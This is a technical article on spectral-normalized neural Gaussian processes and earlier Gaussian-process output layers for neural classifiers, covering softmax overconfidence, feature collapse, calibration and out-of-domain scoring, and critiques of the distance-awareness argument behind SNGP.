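# Spectral-normalized neural Gaussian processes and Gaussian process output layers

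## Softmax confidence, Gaussian processes and how uncertainty is scored

A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is a neural-network classifier that returns both a prediction and an estimate of its uncertainty from one pass over an input. Researchers at Google published the method in 2020. It is designed to have low confidence on inputs unlike anything in the training set, where ordinary classifiers are often very confident. SNGP replaces the last layer of an ordinary classifier with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases with distance from its training data. It also applies spectral normalization to the earlier layers to limit how much they can distort the distances between inputs.

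The uncertainty at issue is mostly epistemic, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real ambiguity, such as a handwritten 3 that could pass for an 8, and more examples do not remove it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the split is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its features. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the behaviour people want by fitting a model to a sine curve using only inputs between −π and π. Outside that range, the predictions go wrong and the error band widens to show it.

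### What a dense output layer measures

A deep classifier has two parts. The first maps an input x to a vector of hidden features h(x), and the second, the output layer, turns those features into one raw score, or logit, per class. In the usual "dense" output layer each logit is an inner product with a learned weight vector, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

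$$\text{logit}_k(x) = h(x)^\top \beta_k, \qquad p_k(x) = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\text{logit}_j(x)}}.$$

The model's confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

In a simple example with two classes, A and B, and two hidden features, h₁ and h₂, the training examples of A lie close to (−1, 0) and those of B close to (1, 0). Training has produced the logits −h₁ for A and h₁ for B. The probability of B is then 1/(1 + e^(−2h₁)), and the decision boundary is the line h₁ = 0.

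| Hidden features | Where the point lies | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | among the B examples | 0.88 |
| (1, 50) | far from all data | 0.88 |
| (0, 50) | far from all data, on the boundary | 0.50 |
| (10, 0) | far from all data, deep on B's side | 0.999999998 |

The second feature has no effect, and confidence is far higher at the point (10, 0), nine units from the nearest training example, than at the training examples. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) write in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the long journal paper on SNGP, that dense layers in general compute confidence from the distance to the decision boundaries, not the distance to the training data.

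In a large class of networks, the earlier layers provably fail to keep strange inputs away from places like (10, 0). Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built on the ReLU activation, max(0, t). Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is an affine function, Vx + a, on each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on the logits are αVx + a, so the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows linearly with α, and the softmax confidence tends to 1. This holds for almost every x, provided no two rows of V are identical, and dividing all logits by a fixed "temperature" does not change the limit.

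Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far a real image can be scaled, but overconfidence is nearly as severe within that range. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave 99.9% confidence, which took a median scaling factor of 8.1. They then projected the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, and the network still gave over 95% confidence to 99.9% of them. The same network's mean confidence was 0.800 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs that belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 0.949 on the CIFAR-10 test images.

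Very high confidence on familiar inputs may be harmless where the predictions are right. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers against copying, reports a median top probability above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10 evaluation images.

Some remedies keep the softmax. Hein and colleagues penalized confidence on adversarially altered noise images during training, which cut mean confidence on SVHN from 0.800 to 0.263. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like CIFAR-10's, mean confidence stayed at 0.764. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds a class whose probability provably dominates those of the original classes far from the data.

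SNGP is related to another idea in the 2018 paper, which is to make each logit a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training points. Far from all of those points, every logit falls to zero, so the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The prediction there is maximally uncertain, even though the model was never trained on unfamiliar examples. A Gaussian process uses the same kind of function and also provides an explicit variance.

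### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, define it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the variables are the values f(x) of an unknown function, one for each possible input. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between any two of the values, fix the whole distribution. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is

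$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The kernel amplitude σ² is the variance of f at any input before the model has any data, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance between values of f falls as their inputs get farther apart. With both equal to 1, the covariance is 0.61 for inputs one unit apart, 0.14 at two units and 0.01 at three.

That is the prior. Suppose now that there are N training inputs with noisy targets y, where the noise has variance σₙ². Write K for the N × N matrix of kernel values among the training inputs and k\* for the vector of kernel values between a new input x\* and each of them. Conditioning the joint Gaussian on the data gives the posterior, again a GP, with mean and variance

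$$m(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

The variance is its prior value minus an amount that depends on how similar x\* is to the training inputs. The targets y do not appear in the variance formula.

With one training point at x = 0, target y = 1 and noise variance 0.1, the matrix is the number 1.1, and the formulas become m = k\*/1.1 and v = 1 − k\*²/1.1.

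| New input x\* | Kernel value k\* | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

By three units out the mean has returned to zero and the variance to its maximum. The model has gone back to its prior.

Suppose a second training point is added at x = 2 with target −1. At x = 1, halfway between the two points, the mean is 0 because the opposing targets cancel. The mean is also 0 far from both points, where there is no evidence. The variance is 0.40 at the midpoint and 1 far away, so it distinguishes conflicting evidence from no evidence, which the mean alone cannot do.

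How far counts as "far" depends on the length scale, which someone has to choose or fit. With ℓ = 3 and the single training point, the variance at x = 3 is only 0.67, the same value the table gives for x = 1.

Two obstacles make exact GPs impractical for large classifiers. The first is the amount of computation. The formulas require inverting an N × N matrix, where N is the number of training cases, or computing an equivalent factorization, which takes N³/6 operations according to Rasmussen and Williams. Their robot-arm example has 44,484 training cases, which would require about 15 trillion operations on a matrix of two billion entries. They instead used an approximation built on 4,096 cases. If the GP's inputs are a network's hidden features, each training step also changes the features and therefore the matrix.

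The other obstacle is specific to classification. The closed formulas exist because a Gaussian prior combined with Gaussian noise yields a Gaussian posterior, but class labels do not have Gaussian noise. A GP classifier turns f(x) into a probability with a sigmoid, or a softmax for several classes. The product of a Gaussian with many sigmoids is not Gaussian, so neither the posterior nor the prediction has an exact formula. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compared the available approximations with long sampling runs and preferred expectation propagation unless computing time was very limited. SNGP uses the Laplace approximation, a method from the same comparison that takes less computation, along with random Fourier features to avoid the N × N matrix. Other hybrids use inducing points to avoid that matrix.

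### Feature collapse

Distance between raw images is a poor measure of their similarity, since shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change almost every pixel value. It is therefore natural to run the GP on the hidden features h(x) instead. The GP then depends on the input only through h, so the guarantee in the table above can fail.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, gave the failure its name. Feature collapse is the mapping of clearly different inputs to nearly the same hidden features. A year later van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, drew it in two dimensions. Picture a plane with two round clouds of training points, one per class, and a grid of unrelated points spread over the rest. A star marks one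 grid point that is well away from both clouds. An unconstrained network trained to separate the clouds squashes the whole plane onto a single line, and the star comes down on top of one class's training data. A GP on these features computes a kernel value close to 1 for the star. In the one-point example above, that means a variance of 0.09 where it ought to be 1.00. The GP's arithmetic is right, but the distance it needed has already gone.

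Networks can have good reason to discard information about their inputs. In their 2020 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues consider two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard Gaussian, with a label that depends only on the sign of x₁. The most accurate classifier ignores x₂. The input (1, 1000) is far from the training data, but a network that ignores x₂ gives it the same output as (1, 0). Whether that is a fault depends on facts outside the dataset, such as what x₂ measures. A doctor would want a warning if x₂ were a medical measurement, but ignoring it would be correct if it were the surface temperature of a distant planet. Forcing h to preserve distances (the bi-Lipschitz condition, which bounds how much h can stretch or shrink any distance) therefore adds an assumption that the labels do not supply, and it can reduce accuracy.

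### Scores

Experiments on uncertainty test models under distribution shift or on out-of-domain (OOD) detection. Under distribution shift, the inputs change but the classes stay the same, as when photographs are blurred or noisy. Every input still has a correct label, so these experiments measure whether the model stays accurate and whether its confidence falls if its accuracy does. CIFAR-10-C, which applies graded corruptions to CIFAR-10 images, is a common example. In OOD detection, the new inputs come from a source or class that the training data did not cover, such as house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 model. None of the available labels is correct, so these experiments measure whether the model's uncertainty separates the new inputs from familiar ones. A method can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

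For inputs that have a right answer, three scores recur:

- Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It takes no notice of confidence.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If a model gives 90% confidence to 100 images and gets 80 right, that group's gap is 0.10.
- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true class. With p = 0.9 the penalty is 0.11; with p = 0.001 it is 6.9, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the total.

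ECE is the most quoted of these and the easiest for a poor model to do well on. Liu and colleagues point out that a predictor can ignore its input and still be perfectly calibrated. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class probability 0.1 has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 10%. Its NLL is poor, at 2.3 per image. NLL is a proper scoring rule, which means that the true probabilities minimize its expected value. Gillis and Trappenberg add that ECE is sensitive to how predictions are grouped, and that good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour under shift.

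OOD detection is measured with ranking metrics. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-domain one. An AUROC of 0.5 matches random guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Hein and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network reached 0.850 against SVHN using softmax confidence alone, so a plain softmax is a weak but still useful detector. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) combines precision, the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, with recall, the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The AUPR of random guessing depends on the share of OOD inputs in the test set. With SVHN's 26,032 test images as the OOD class and CIFAR-10's 10,000 as in-domain, it is about 0.72.

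Neither ranking score reveals much about the worst cases. Valdenegro-Toro shows a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. Uncertainty is higher on the clothing overall, but some clothing images get very low uncertainty and some ordinary digits get high uncertainty.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Most methods that compete with SNGP run a network more than once. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced deep ensembles, which train M networks from different random starts and average their predicted probabilities. Disagreement among the members lowers the averaged confidence. M = 5 is common, and it requires five training runs, five sets of weights in memory and five forward passes per input. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard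 for uncertainty in deep learning, although their advantage shrinks when the individual members are well calibrated.

Averaging helps only where the ensemble members differ. In the two-feature example, two networks whose boundaries tilt slightly in opposite directions, with logit gaps of 2h₁ + 0.1h₂ and 2h₁ − 0.1h₂, fit the training data equally well. At (1, 50) they disagree, and the averaged probability of B drops from 0.88 to 0.52. At (10, 0) both are as certain as before, and so is their average. In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues found this pattern on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, where their deep ensemble was uncertain only along the decision boundary.

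Monte Carlo dropout trains only one network but runs each input through it S times to make a prediction. Dropout switches off a random subset of hidden units at each training step and normally stops after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, so it switches off different units in each pass, then averages the results. The S thinned networks share weights and behave similarly, so the method tends to understate uncertainty far from the training data, and it generally does worse than a deep ensemble under distribution shift.

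## Gaussian processes on learned features, 2007 to 2019

The hybrids that preceded SNGP share one construction. They take a network's hidden features h(x) and apply an ordinary kernel k, such as the RBF kernel, to them:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x, x') = k\big(h(x), h(x')\big).$$

This "deep kernel" is a valid kernel on the original inputs, so the formulas for the posterior mean and variance still hold. The network's weights become kernel parameters, alongside the length scale and the amplitude. A deep kernel can therefore have millions of parameters, compared with a few for an RBF kernel. The early papers differ mainly in how they set the deep kernel's parameters.

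### From pretrained features to joint training

In *Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes* (2007), Salakhutdinov and Hinton took their features from a deep belief net, which learns one layer at a time to model unlabelled data. They put a GP on the top layer and then adjusted the network's weights to increase the GP's marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training targets, averaged over all the functions the model allows. Their main task was to estimate how far a photographed face had been rotated, using 12,000 training images, of which 1,000 had labels. The root mean squared error was 16.33 degrees for a GP on raw pixels, 11.22 for a GP on the pretrained features and 6.42 after the weights were adjusted.

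The pretraining probably also protected the features from collapse, although nobody was looking for collapse in 2007. The top-level features allowed a fairly accurate reconstruction of the image, so they must have kept most of its information, and the labels only refined them. Salakhutdinov and Hinton did not test the variance on unfamiliar inputs. They reported prediction error and, for classification, how well the model separated the known classes.

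*Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression* (Calandra, Peters and colleagues, 2014) dropped the unsupervised stage and trained a small network and a GP together on the marginal likelihood alone. One test was a step function, equal to 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, which a standard GP fits poorly because it assumes smoothness. The network learned to put the jump into the features, so the GP had a smooth function to fit.

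The 100 training inputs came from a standard Gaussian, so hardly any can have been beyond ±3, but the test inputs ran from −5 to 5. Calandra and colleagues report, as a point in the model's favour, that its uncertainty stayed small over the whole range. Its predictions beyond the training data were right, since the step function is flat on both sides, but the model had no data there to justify such small uncertainty. Its sigmoid units level off for large inputs, so x = 5 probably got almost the same features as x = 2, and therefore a similarly small uncertainty from the GP.

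Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues introduced the name "deep kernel learning" in their 2015 paper *Deep Kernel Learning*. They first trained a network on squared error, then fitted a GP to its top-level features, and finally trained both jointly on the marginal likelihood. To handle large datasets, they used inducing points, which are pseudo-inputs that stand in for the training data. They placed these on a regular grid in feature space, so computation time grew roughly in proportion to N instead of N³. The grid works best in five dimensions or fewer, so their networks for tabular data ended in only two features, even for a dataset with 385 input values per example.

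On 16 regression datasets, the largest with two million examples, the deep kernel's error was equal to or lower than that of the same network without a GP. On the largest dataset, the error was 0.058 for the network and 0.050 for the deep kernel with an RBF base. These errors depend only on the predicted mean, so they don't measure how accurate the predicted variance is. The paper shows predictive intervals for another step function but gives no score for them. It also claims that the marginal likelihood calibrates the model's complexity automatically, "without the need for regularization or cross-validation", but this turned out to be wrong for kernels with this many parameters.

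### Classifiers: SV-DKL and GPDNN

Class labels rule out an exact marginal likelihood. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning*, therefore maximized a lower bound on it, using the GP's values u at the inducing points and a Gaussian approximation q(u) to their posterior:

$$\log p(y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(y \mid f)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big).$$

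The expectation is higher when the model fits the labels better, and the KL term penalizes q(u) for diverging from the GP prior p(u). Because the expectation is a sum over examples, training can use small batches. In the resulting method, SV-DKL, the network produces one feature per class, each feature gets its own GP, and a learned matrix mixes the GPs' outputs before the softmax. As in 2015, joint training started from a pretrained network.

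Their main measure was accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 75.9% for a plain convolutional network to 76.3% with a GP on its fixed features and 77.0% with joint training. For predicting delays on 5.9 million flight records, the corresponding figures were 77.3%, 77.5% and 78.1%. The supplement also gives NLL, which improved clearly on some tabular data, such as a forest-cover dataset (0.435 to 0.365), but hardly at all on images (0.738 to 0.734 on CIFAR-10 and 0.309 to 0.308 on SVHN). Each test set came from the same source as its training data.

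Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) examined unfamiliar inputs in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*. Their model, GPDNN, applies a GP to the whole top hidden layer, using inducing points with learned positions. It replaces the softmax with a rule that gives probability 0.999 to the class with the highest GP output and shares the remaining 0.001 among the others, then averages over the GP's uncertainty about which output is highest. They could not train the model from a random start on CIFAR-10, so they trained an ordinary network for at least 225 epochs before attaching the GP.

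Much of the paper concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The fast gradient sign method creates them by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's loss. Under this attack, GPDNN's error on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, grew much more slowly than the plain network's. A stronger optimization attack failed on 381 of 1,000 images. But images made to fool the plain network fooled GPDNN more often than images made to fool GPDNN. This suggests that the gradient attack searched poorly on the GP model, so its failures are weak evidence of robustness.

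The transfer tests are more informative about uncertainty. Bradshaw and colleagues trained on MNIST and tested on other digit datasets, including the handwritten digits of Semeion and the house numbers of SVHN. For comparison, a uniform guess scores an NLL of 2.30.

| Test set | Network accuracy | GPDNN accuracy | Network NLL | GPDNN NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% | 99.3% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
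| Semeion | 24.9% | 32.0% | 9.61 | 2.84 |
| SVHN | 30.4% | 27.6% | 4.69 | 2.15 |

Part of the improvement could be an artefact, because GPDNN never gives a class a probability below about 0.0001, so its NLL on any image cannot exceed 9.1. The cap explains only some of the improvement, because a GPDNN that was always certain and 32% accurate would have an NLL of about 6.2 on Semeion, and the actual NLL was 2.84. The model was therefore less confident, though its NLL was still worse than that of uniform guessing. With a deeper base network, the GP improved NLL on Semeion from 4.84 to 3.46 but cut accuracy from 45.0% to 31.7%.

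### Making only the last layer Bayesian

A simpler approach keeps the trained network but puts a probability distribution over the weights of its linear output layer. This amounts to a GP with a linear kernel on h(x). The matrix to invert has one row per feature instead of one per training example, so the method takes little compute on large datasets.

Jasper Snoek and colleagues used a model of this kind in 2015 for Bayesian optimization, which uses a model's predictions and uncertainty to choose the next setting to try in a resource-intensive search. Wilson and colleagues describe the results on tuning the parameters of a deep network as promising. In 2018 Carlos Riquelme, George Tucker and Snoek compared Bayesian networks on bandit problems, in which an agent learns by trial which action gives the highest reward. The agent can draw one set of weights from the posterior and act as if it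 were correct, so wide uncertainty leads to exploration. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, call this "neural linear" model one of the most popular of its time, though two of the three researchers had found that it needed considerable tuning to do well at regression.

Suppose that the posterior over the last layer's weights is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. In a two-class problem, the gap between the logits then has

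$$\text{mean } h(x)^\top \mu, \qquad \text{variance } h(x)^\top \Sigma\, h(x).$$

In the earlier two-feature example, the ordinary layer has a logit gap of 2h₁. Let the weight on h₁ now have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The training examples all have h₂ near zero, so they carry almost no information about the weight on h₂, and it keeps its prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaging the probability of B over these weights gives:

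| Hidden features | Ordinary layer | Bayesian linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), among the B examples | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| (1, 50) | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| (10, 0) | 0.999999998 | 0.98 |
| (1000, 0) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The Bayesian layer corrects the prediction in the second row, where the input is unusual in a direction the training data did not cover. It only partly corrects the predictions in the last two rows. Multiplying the features by a large factor multiplies the mean and the standard deviation of the gap equally, so their ratio stays at 2. The probability therefore approaches 0.977, the chance that a Gaussian variable lies above a point two standard deviations below its mean. An RBF GP would return to 0.50 at all three distant points.

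The ceiling also rises as data accumulate, which is the wrong direction. If more examples near (−1, 0) and (1, 0) halve the standard deviation of the weight on h₁, the ceiling rises to 0.99997, even though no data have been collected near (1000, 0).

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed Gaussian approximations over the weights of ReLU networks. They concluded that even an approximation over only the last layer's weights, which takes little compute, fixes arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. The example is consistent with that if "fixes" means that confidence no longer tends to 1, though it may stay above that of a uniform guess.

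A linear layer also cannot detect a gap in the middle of the data. Its variance is a convex function of the features, so the variance between two training points never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points. In the earlier two-point example, the RBF GP's variance was higher between the training points than at them. A Bayesian last layer does not protect against feature collapse either. On a half-moons dataset, Bradshaw and colleagues found that the linear kernel stayed confident farther from the data than the RBF kernel.

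### Calibration tests and dropout

Tran, Bonilla and colleagues (2018) showed in *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes* that a GP layer does not always give a network trustworthy probabilities, although several groups had by then claimed or assumed that it does. They plotted accuracy against confidence on CIFAR-100 and found that GPDNN was underconfident, while SV-DKL and a convolutional GP with no network underneath were overconfident. These were ordinary test images, so the miscalibration did not depend on distribution shift.

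Their own model, CNN+GP(RF), which later papers call MCD-GP, approximates the GP with random features, which are m nonlinear functions of h(x) whose inner products approximate the kernel. If Φ is the N × m matrix of their values on the training set, then K ≈ ΦΦᵀ, and the GP becomes a Bayesian linear model on those functions. Monte Carlo dropout gives approximate uncertainty over the linear weights and the convolutional filters.

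With a 150-layer network, the model reached an ECE of 0.050 and an error rate of 35.1% on CIFAR-100. Tran and colleagues found it considerably better than the other GP hybrids. But an ordinary convolutional network with Monte Carlo dropout and no GP did almost as well, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the dropout. When they added dropout to the filters of GPDNN, it matched their model on CIFAR-10 with a shallow network, and both had an ECE of 0.012. But GPDNN with dropout failed to train properly on CIFAR-100 with the deep network, and misclassified 82% of the images.

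The GPDNN experiments mainly used an arc-cosine kernel, whose random features are ReLU units. Its values grow with the size of the feature vectors, so the model, unlike an RBF GP, does not return to its prior far from the data. When trained on MNIST digits and tested on images of letters, GPDNN performed about as well as plain Monte Carlo dropout. It was very uncertain about the letters with a shallow network, but confident about a large fraction of them with a deeper one. This could happen if the deeper network mapped letters onto the features of digits, but the experiment did not examine the features.

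### Why the marginal likelihood makes features alike

The explanation that Ober and colleagues gave in 2021 concerns the training objective. For regression with N training points, the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left|K + \sigma_n^2 I\right| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y.$$

The second term measures how well the model fits the targets. The first is the complexity penalty, which people had relied on to prevent overfitting. The determinant in it is large when the training points are nearly uncorrelated and small when they are nearly interchangeable.

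Write K + σₙ²I as σ²M, where σ² is the kernel amplitude and M holds the correlations, plus the noise variance as a fraction τ of the amplitude. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = yᵀM⁻¹y/N. Putting this back into the fit term gives exactly −N/2, whatever the kernel. Once training has found the best amplitude, any difference between two kernels must therefore come from the penalty,

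$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(N\log\sigma^2 + \log|M|\right).$$

Two training points are enough to show what this rewards. Let ρ be the correlation that the deep kernel gives them, which is 1 if their features are identical and near 0 if they are far apart. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\tau & \rho \\ \rho & 1+\tau \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |M| = (1+\tau)^2 - \rho^2.$$

If both targets equal 1, the best amplitude is 1/(1 + τ + ρ), and the penalty simplifies to ½ log[(1 + τ − ρ)/(1 + τ + ρ)]. If the targets are 1 and −1, the sign flips. With τ = 0.1, the log marginal likelihood changes as follows relative to uncorrelated points:

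| Correlation ρ | Determinant of M | Change, equal targets | Change, opposite targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | +0.49 | −0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | +1.15 | −1.15 |
| 1 | 0.21 | +1.52 | −1.52 |

When two points have the same target, the best solution gives them identical features, however different their inputs are. Making the features identical does not lower the squared error further once the network predicts both targets correctly, because the error is already zero.

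A standard RBF kernel can exploit this only to a limited extent. Its length scale affects every pair of points, so raising the correlation between points with equal targets also raises it between points with opposite targets, which lowers the likelihood. A network can adjust the correlation of each pair separately. With many points, it can even make nearly all the correlations high, as long as the small remaining differences align with the targets.

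Ober and colleagues saw this on a one-dimensional dataset of 200 points. The deep kernel's correlations were close to 1 across the whole input range, and its predictions were jagged between the training points and erratic beyond them. The same network trained on squared error overfitted less.

Ober and colleagues then tested five standard regression datasets using full-batch training, which processes all the data at once. By test log-likelihood, the deep kernel was worse than the plain network on three datasets and better on two. A better training objective did not reliably mean better test performance. On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, full-batch training reached a log marginal likelihood of 3.01 per point, while training in small batches reached a lower bound of only 1.21. But the test log-likelihood was −2.63 for full-batch training and 1.22 for small batches. Ober and colleagues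 conclude that earlier deep kernels worked because the noise from small batches acts as a regularizer, not because of the marginal likelihood.

The proof covers only regression, but the bound used for classification contains a similar determinant, evaluated at the inducing points. On CIFAR-10, Ober and colleagues attached a GP to a trained network and either froze the features or kept training them. Accuracy was about 79% in every case.

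| Model | NLL, batches of 100 | NLL, batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| GP on frozen features | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| GP and features trained jointly | 1.13 | 1.45 |

The original network's NLL was 2.05, so the GP layer improved on it even in the worst of these cases. The harm came from joint training, and only with the larger batches. Batch size cannot be the whole explanation, because Wilson and colleagues used batches of 5,000 for SV-DKL's image experiments and still got a slightly better NLL than their plain network.

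Freezing the features prevents the determinant from influencing them, but it does not restore information that ordinary training has already discarded. Ober and colleagues preferred to treat the network's weights as uncertain too and average over samples of them. On the one-dimensional dataset, this removed the overfitting, and the uncertainty grew outside the data as it should. On CIFAR-10, it gave an NLL of 1.11 and an ECE of 0.13, compared with 1.89 and 0.18 for a network sampled in the same way without a GP. But averaging over many sets of weights requires many forward passes, and these hybrids were attractive because they needed only one. SNGP keeps the single pass and instead restricts how the network can move its features, which adds settings to tune on validation data.

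## 2020: distance from the training data and spectral normalization

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced SNGP and a theoretical argument for it in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They begin with the best prediction to make about an input that may be unlike the training data, and conclude that a classifier's uncertainty should depend on the input's distance from that data. From this they derive one requirement for the output layer and one for the hidden layers, where they apply spectral normalization. The 2022 journal paper keeps the structure of the argument but qualifies several steps.

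### The best prediction in the worst case

Suppose that every input is either in-domain, meaning it comes from the part of the input space that supplied the training data, or OOD. A weather chatbot, for example, is trained on questions about the weather, but its users can type anything. The model can learn the class probabilities of in-domain inputs from its training data, but not those of OOD inputs, so no amount of in-domain data lets it minimize its expected loss over all inputs.

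Liu and colleagues minimize the worst case instead. The model chooses its predictions, and an imaginary adversary then chooses the OOD class probabilities that make the expected loss as large as possible. The loss has to be a strictly proper scoring rule, one that only the true probabilities minimize. Log loss (another name for NLL) qualifies, but ECE does not. With K classes, their solution is

$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{in-domain}) + \frac{1}{K}\, P(\text{OOD}),$$

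where p_in is the prediction learned from the training data.

The proof splits the expected loss into an in-domain part and an OOD part. The adversary controls only the OOD part and can choose separately at every input, so the model's prediction can also be optimized one input at a time. At each OOD input, a uniform prediction is best because its log loss is log K whichever class is true. Any other prediction gives some class a probability below 1/K, and the adversary can make that class the true one, which raises the loss above log K. With ten classes, the uniform prediction has a loss of 2.3, while a prediction that gives 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others can have a loss of 4.6.

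Liu and colleagues prove the result for a wider family of losses, the Bregman scores, using a general theorem that the maximum-entropy prediction is also the best in the worst case. The function that defines a Bregman score has to be convex, as it is in both papers' examples, although both papers describe it as strictly concave. If it were concave, the uniform distribution would have the lowest entropy instead of the highest.

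The proof places each input in one domain or the other, so it only justifies using the learned prediction in-domain and the uniform one elsewhere. When the domain is uncertain, the formula's mixture of the two is no longer optimal in the worst case. Take a two-class problem and an input with an 80% chance of being in-domain, where class A would have probability 0.9. Depending on the adversary's choice, the overall probability of A is anywhere from 0.72 to 0.92. The formula gives 0.82, which has a worst-case expected log loss of 0.623. Predicting 0.72 lowers that to 0.593. The practical advice is still sound, since both rules reduce confidence as the chance of being in-domain falls.

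Whether uniform predictions are sensible depends on how adversarial the world is. Liu and colleagues call the rule conservative and say it assumes the classes have very different meanings. If a cancer prognosis model is wrong, for example, the patient may have a type of cancer that needs completely different treatment. But when a CIFAR-10 model is given an image of a pickup truck from CIFAR-100, "truck" is a reasonable answer, and a uniform prediction gives it no more probability than any other class. They also accept that distance from the decision boundary is a suitable measure of uncertainty when all test inputs are in-domain and the aim is to find ambiguous ones.

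### From domain probability to distance

The formula requires the probability that an input is in-domain. Liu and colleagues infer that the model must be able to measure how far the input is from the training data. This is plausible but does not strictly follow. A model could instead estimate the density of the training inputs. Some OOD inputs are also close to the training data. For example, a handwritten letter O is OOD for a digit classifier but looks almost the same as a zero.

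Their formal definition has a more serious problem. In the 2022 version, a model is distance aware if it has an uncertainty score u(x), such as a variance or an entropy, of the form

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x)\big), \qquad d(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\,\text{distance}(x, x')\,\right],$$

where v is a monotonic function and the average runs over the training data. The 2020 version averages the squared distance. Both papers present a GP with an RBF kernel as a classic model that satisfies the definition, but it satisfies neither version. Two training points, at −5 and 5, are enough to show this. The GP in the table has a length scale and amplitude of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1.

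| Input | Average distance | Average squared distance | GP variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 125 | 1.00 |

Every input from −5 to 5 has the same average distance from the training data, so any function of that distance gives 0 and 5 equal uncertainty. Yet the GP's uncertainty is at its maximum at 0 and low at 5, where there is a training point. Average squared distance is worse, because it is larger at 5 than at 0. For Euclidean distance, it equals the squared distance from the mean of the data plus a constant. The uncertainty of a model that met the 2020 definition would therefore depend only on an input's distance from the mean of the training data, even if there were no data near the mean.

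Distance to the nearest training point would match a GP's variance better, since it is 5 at the input 0 and zero at the input 5. The match would still be inexact. In the earlier example with training points at 0 and 2, the inputs −1 and 1 are both one unit from the nearest point, but the variance is 0.66 at −1 and 0.40 at 1, which has a training point on each side.

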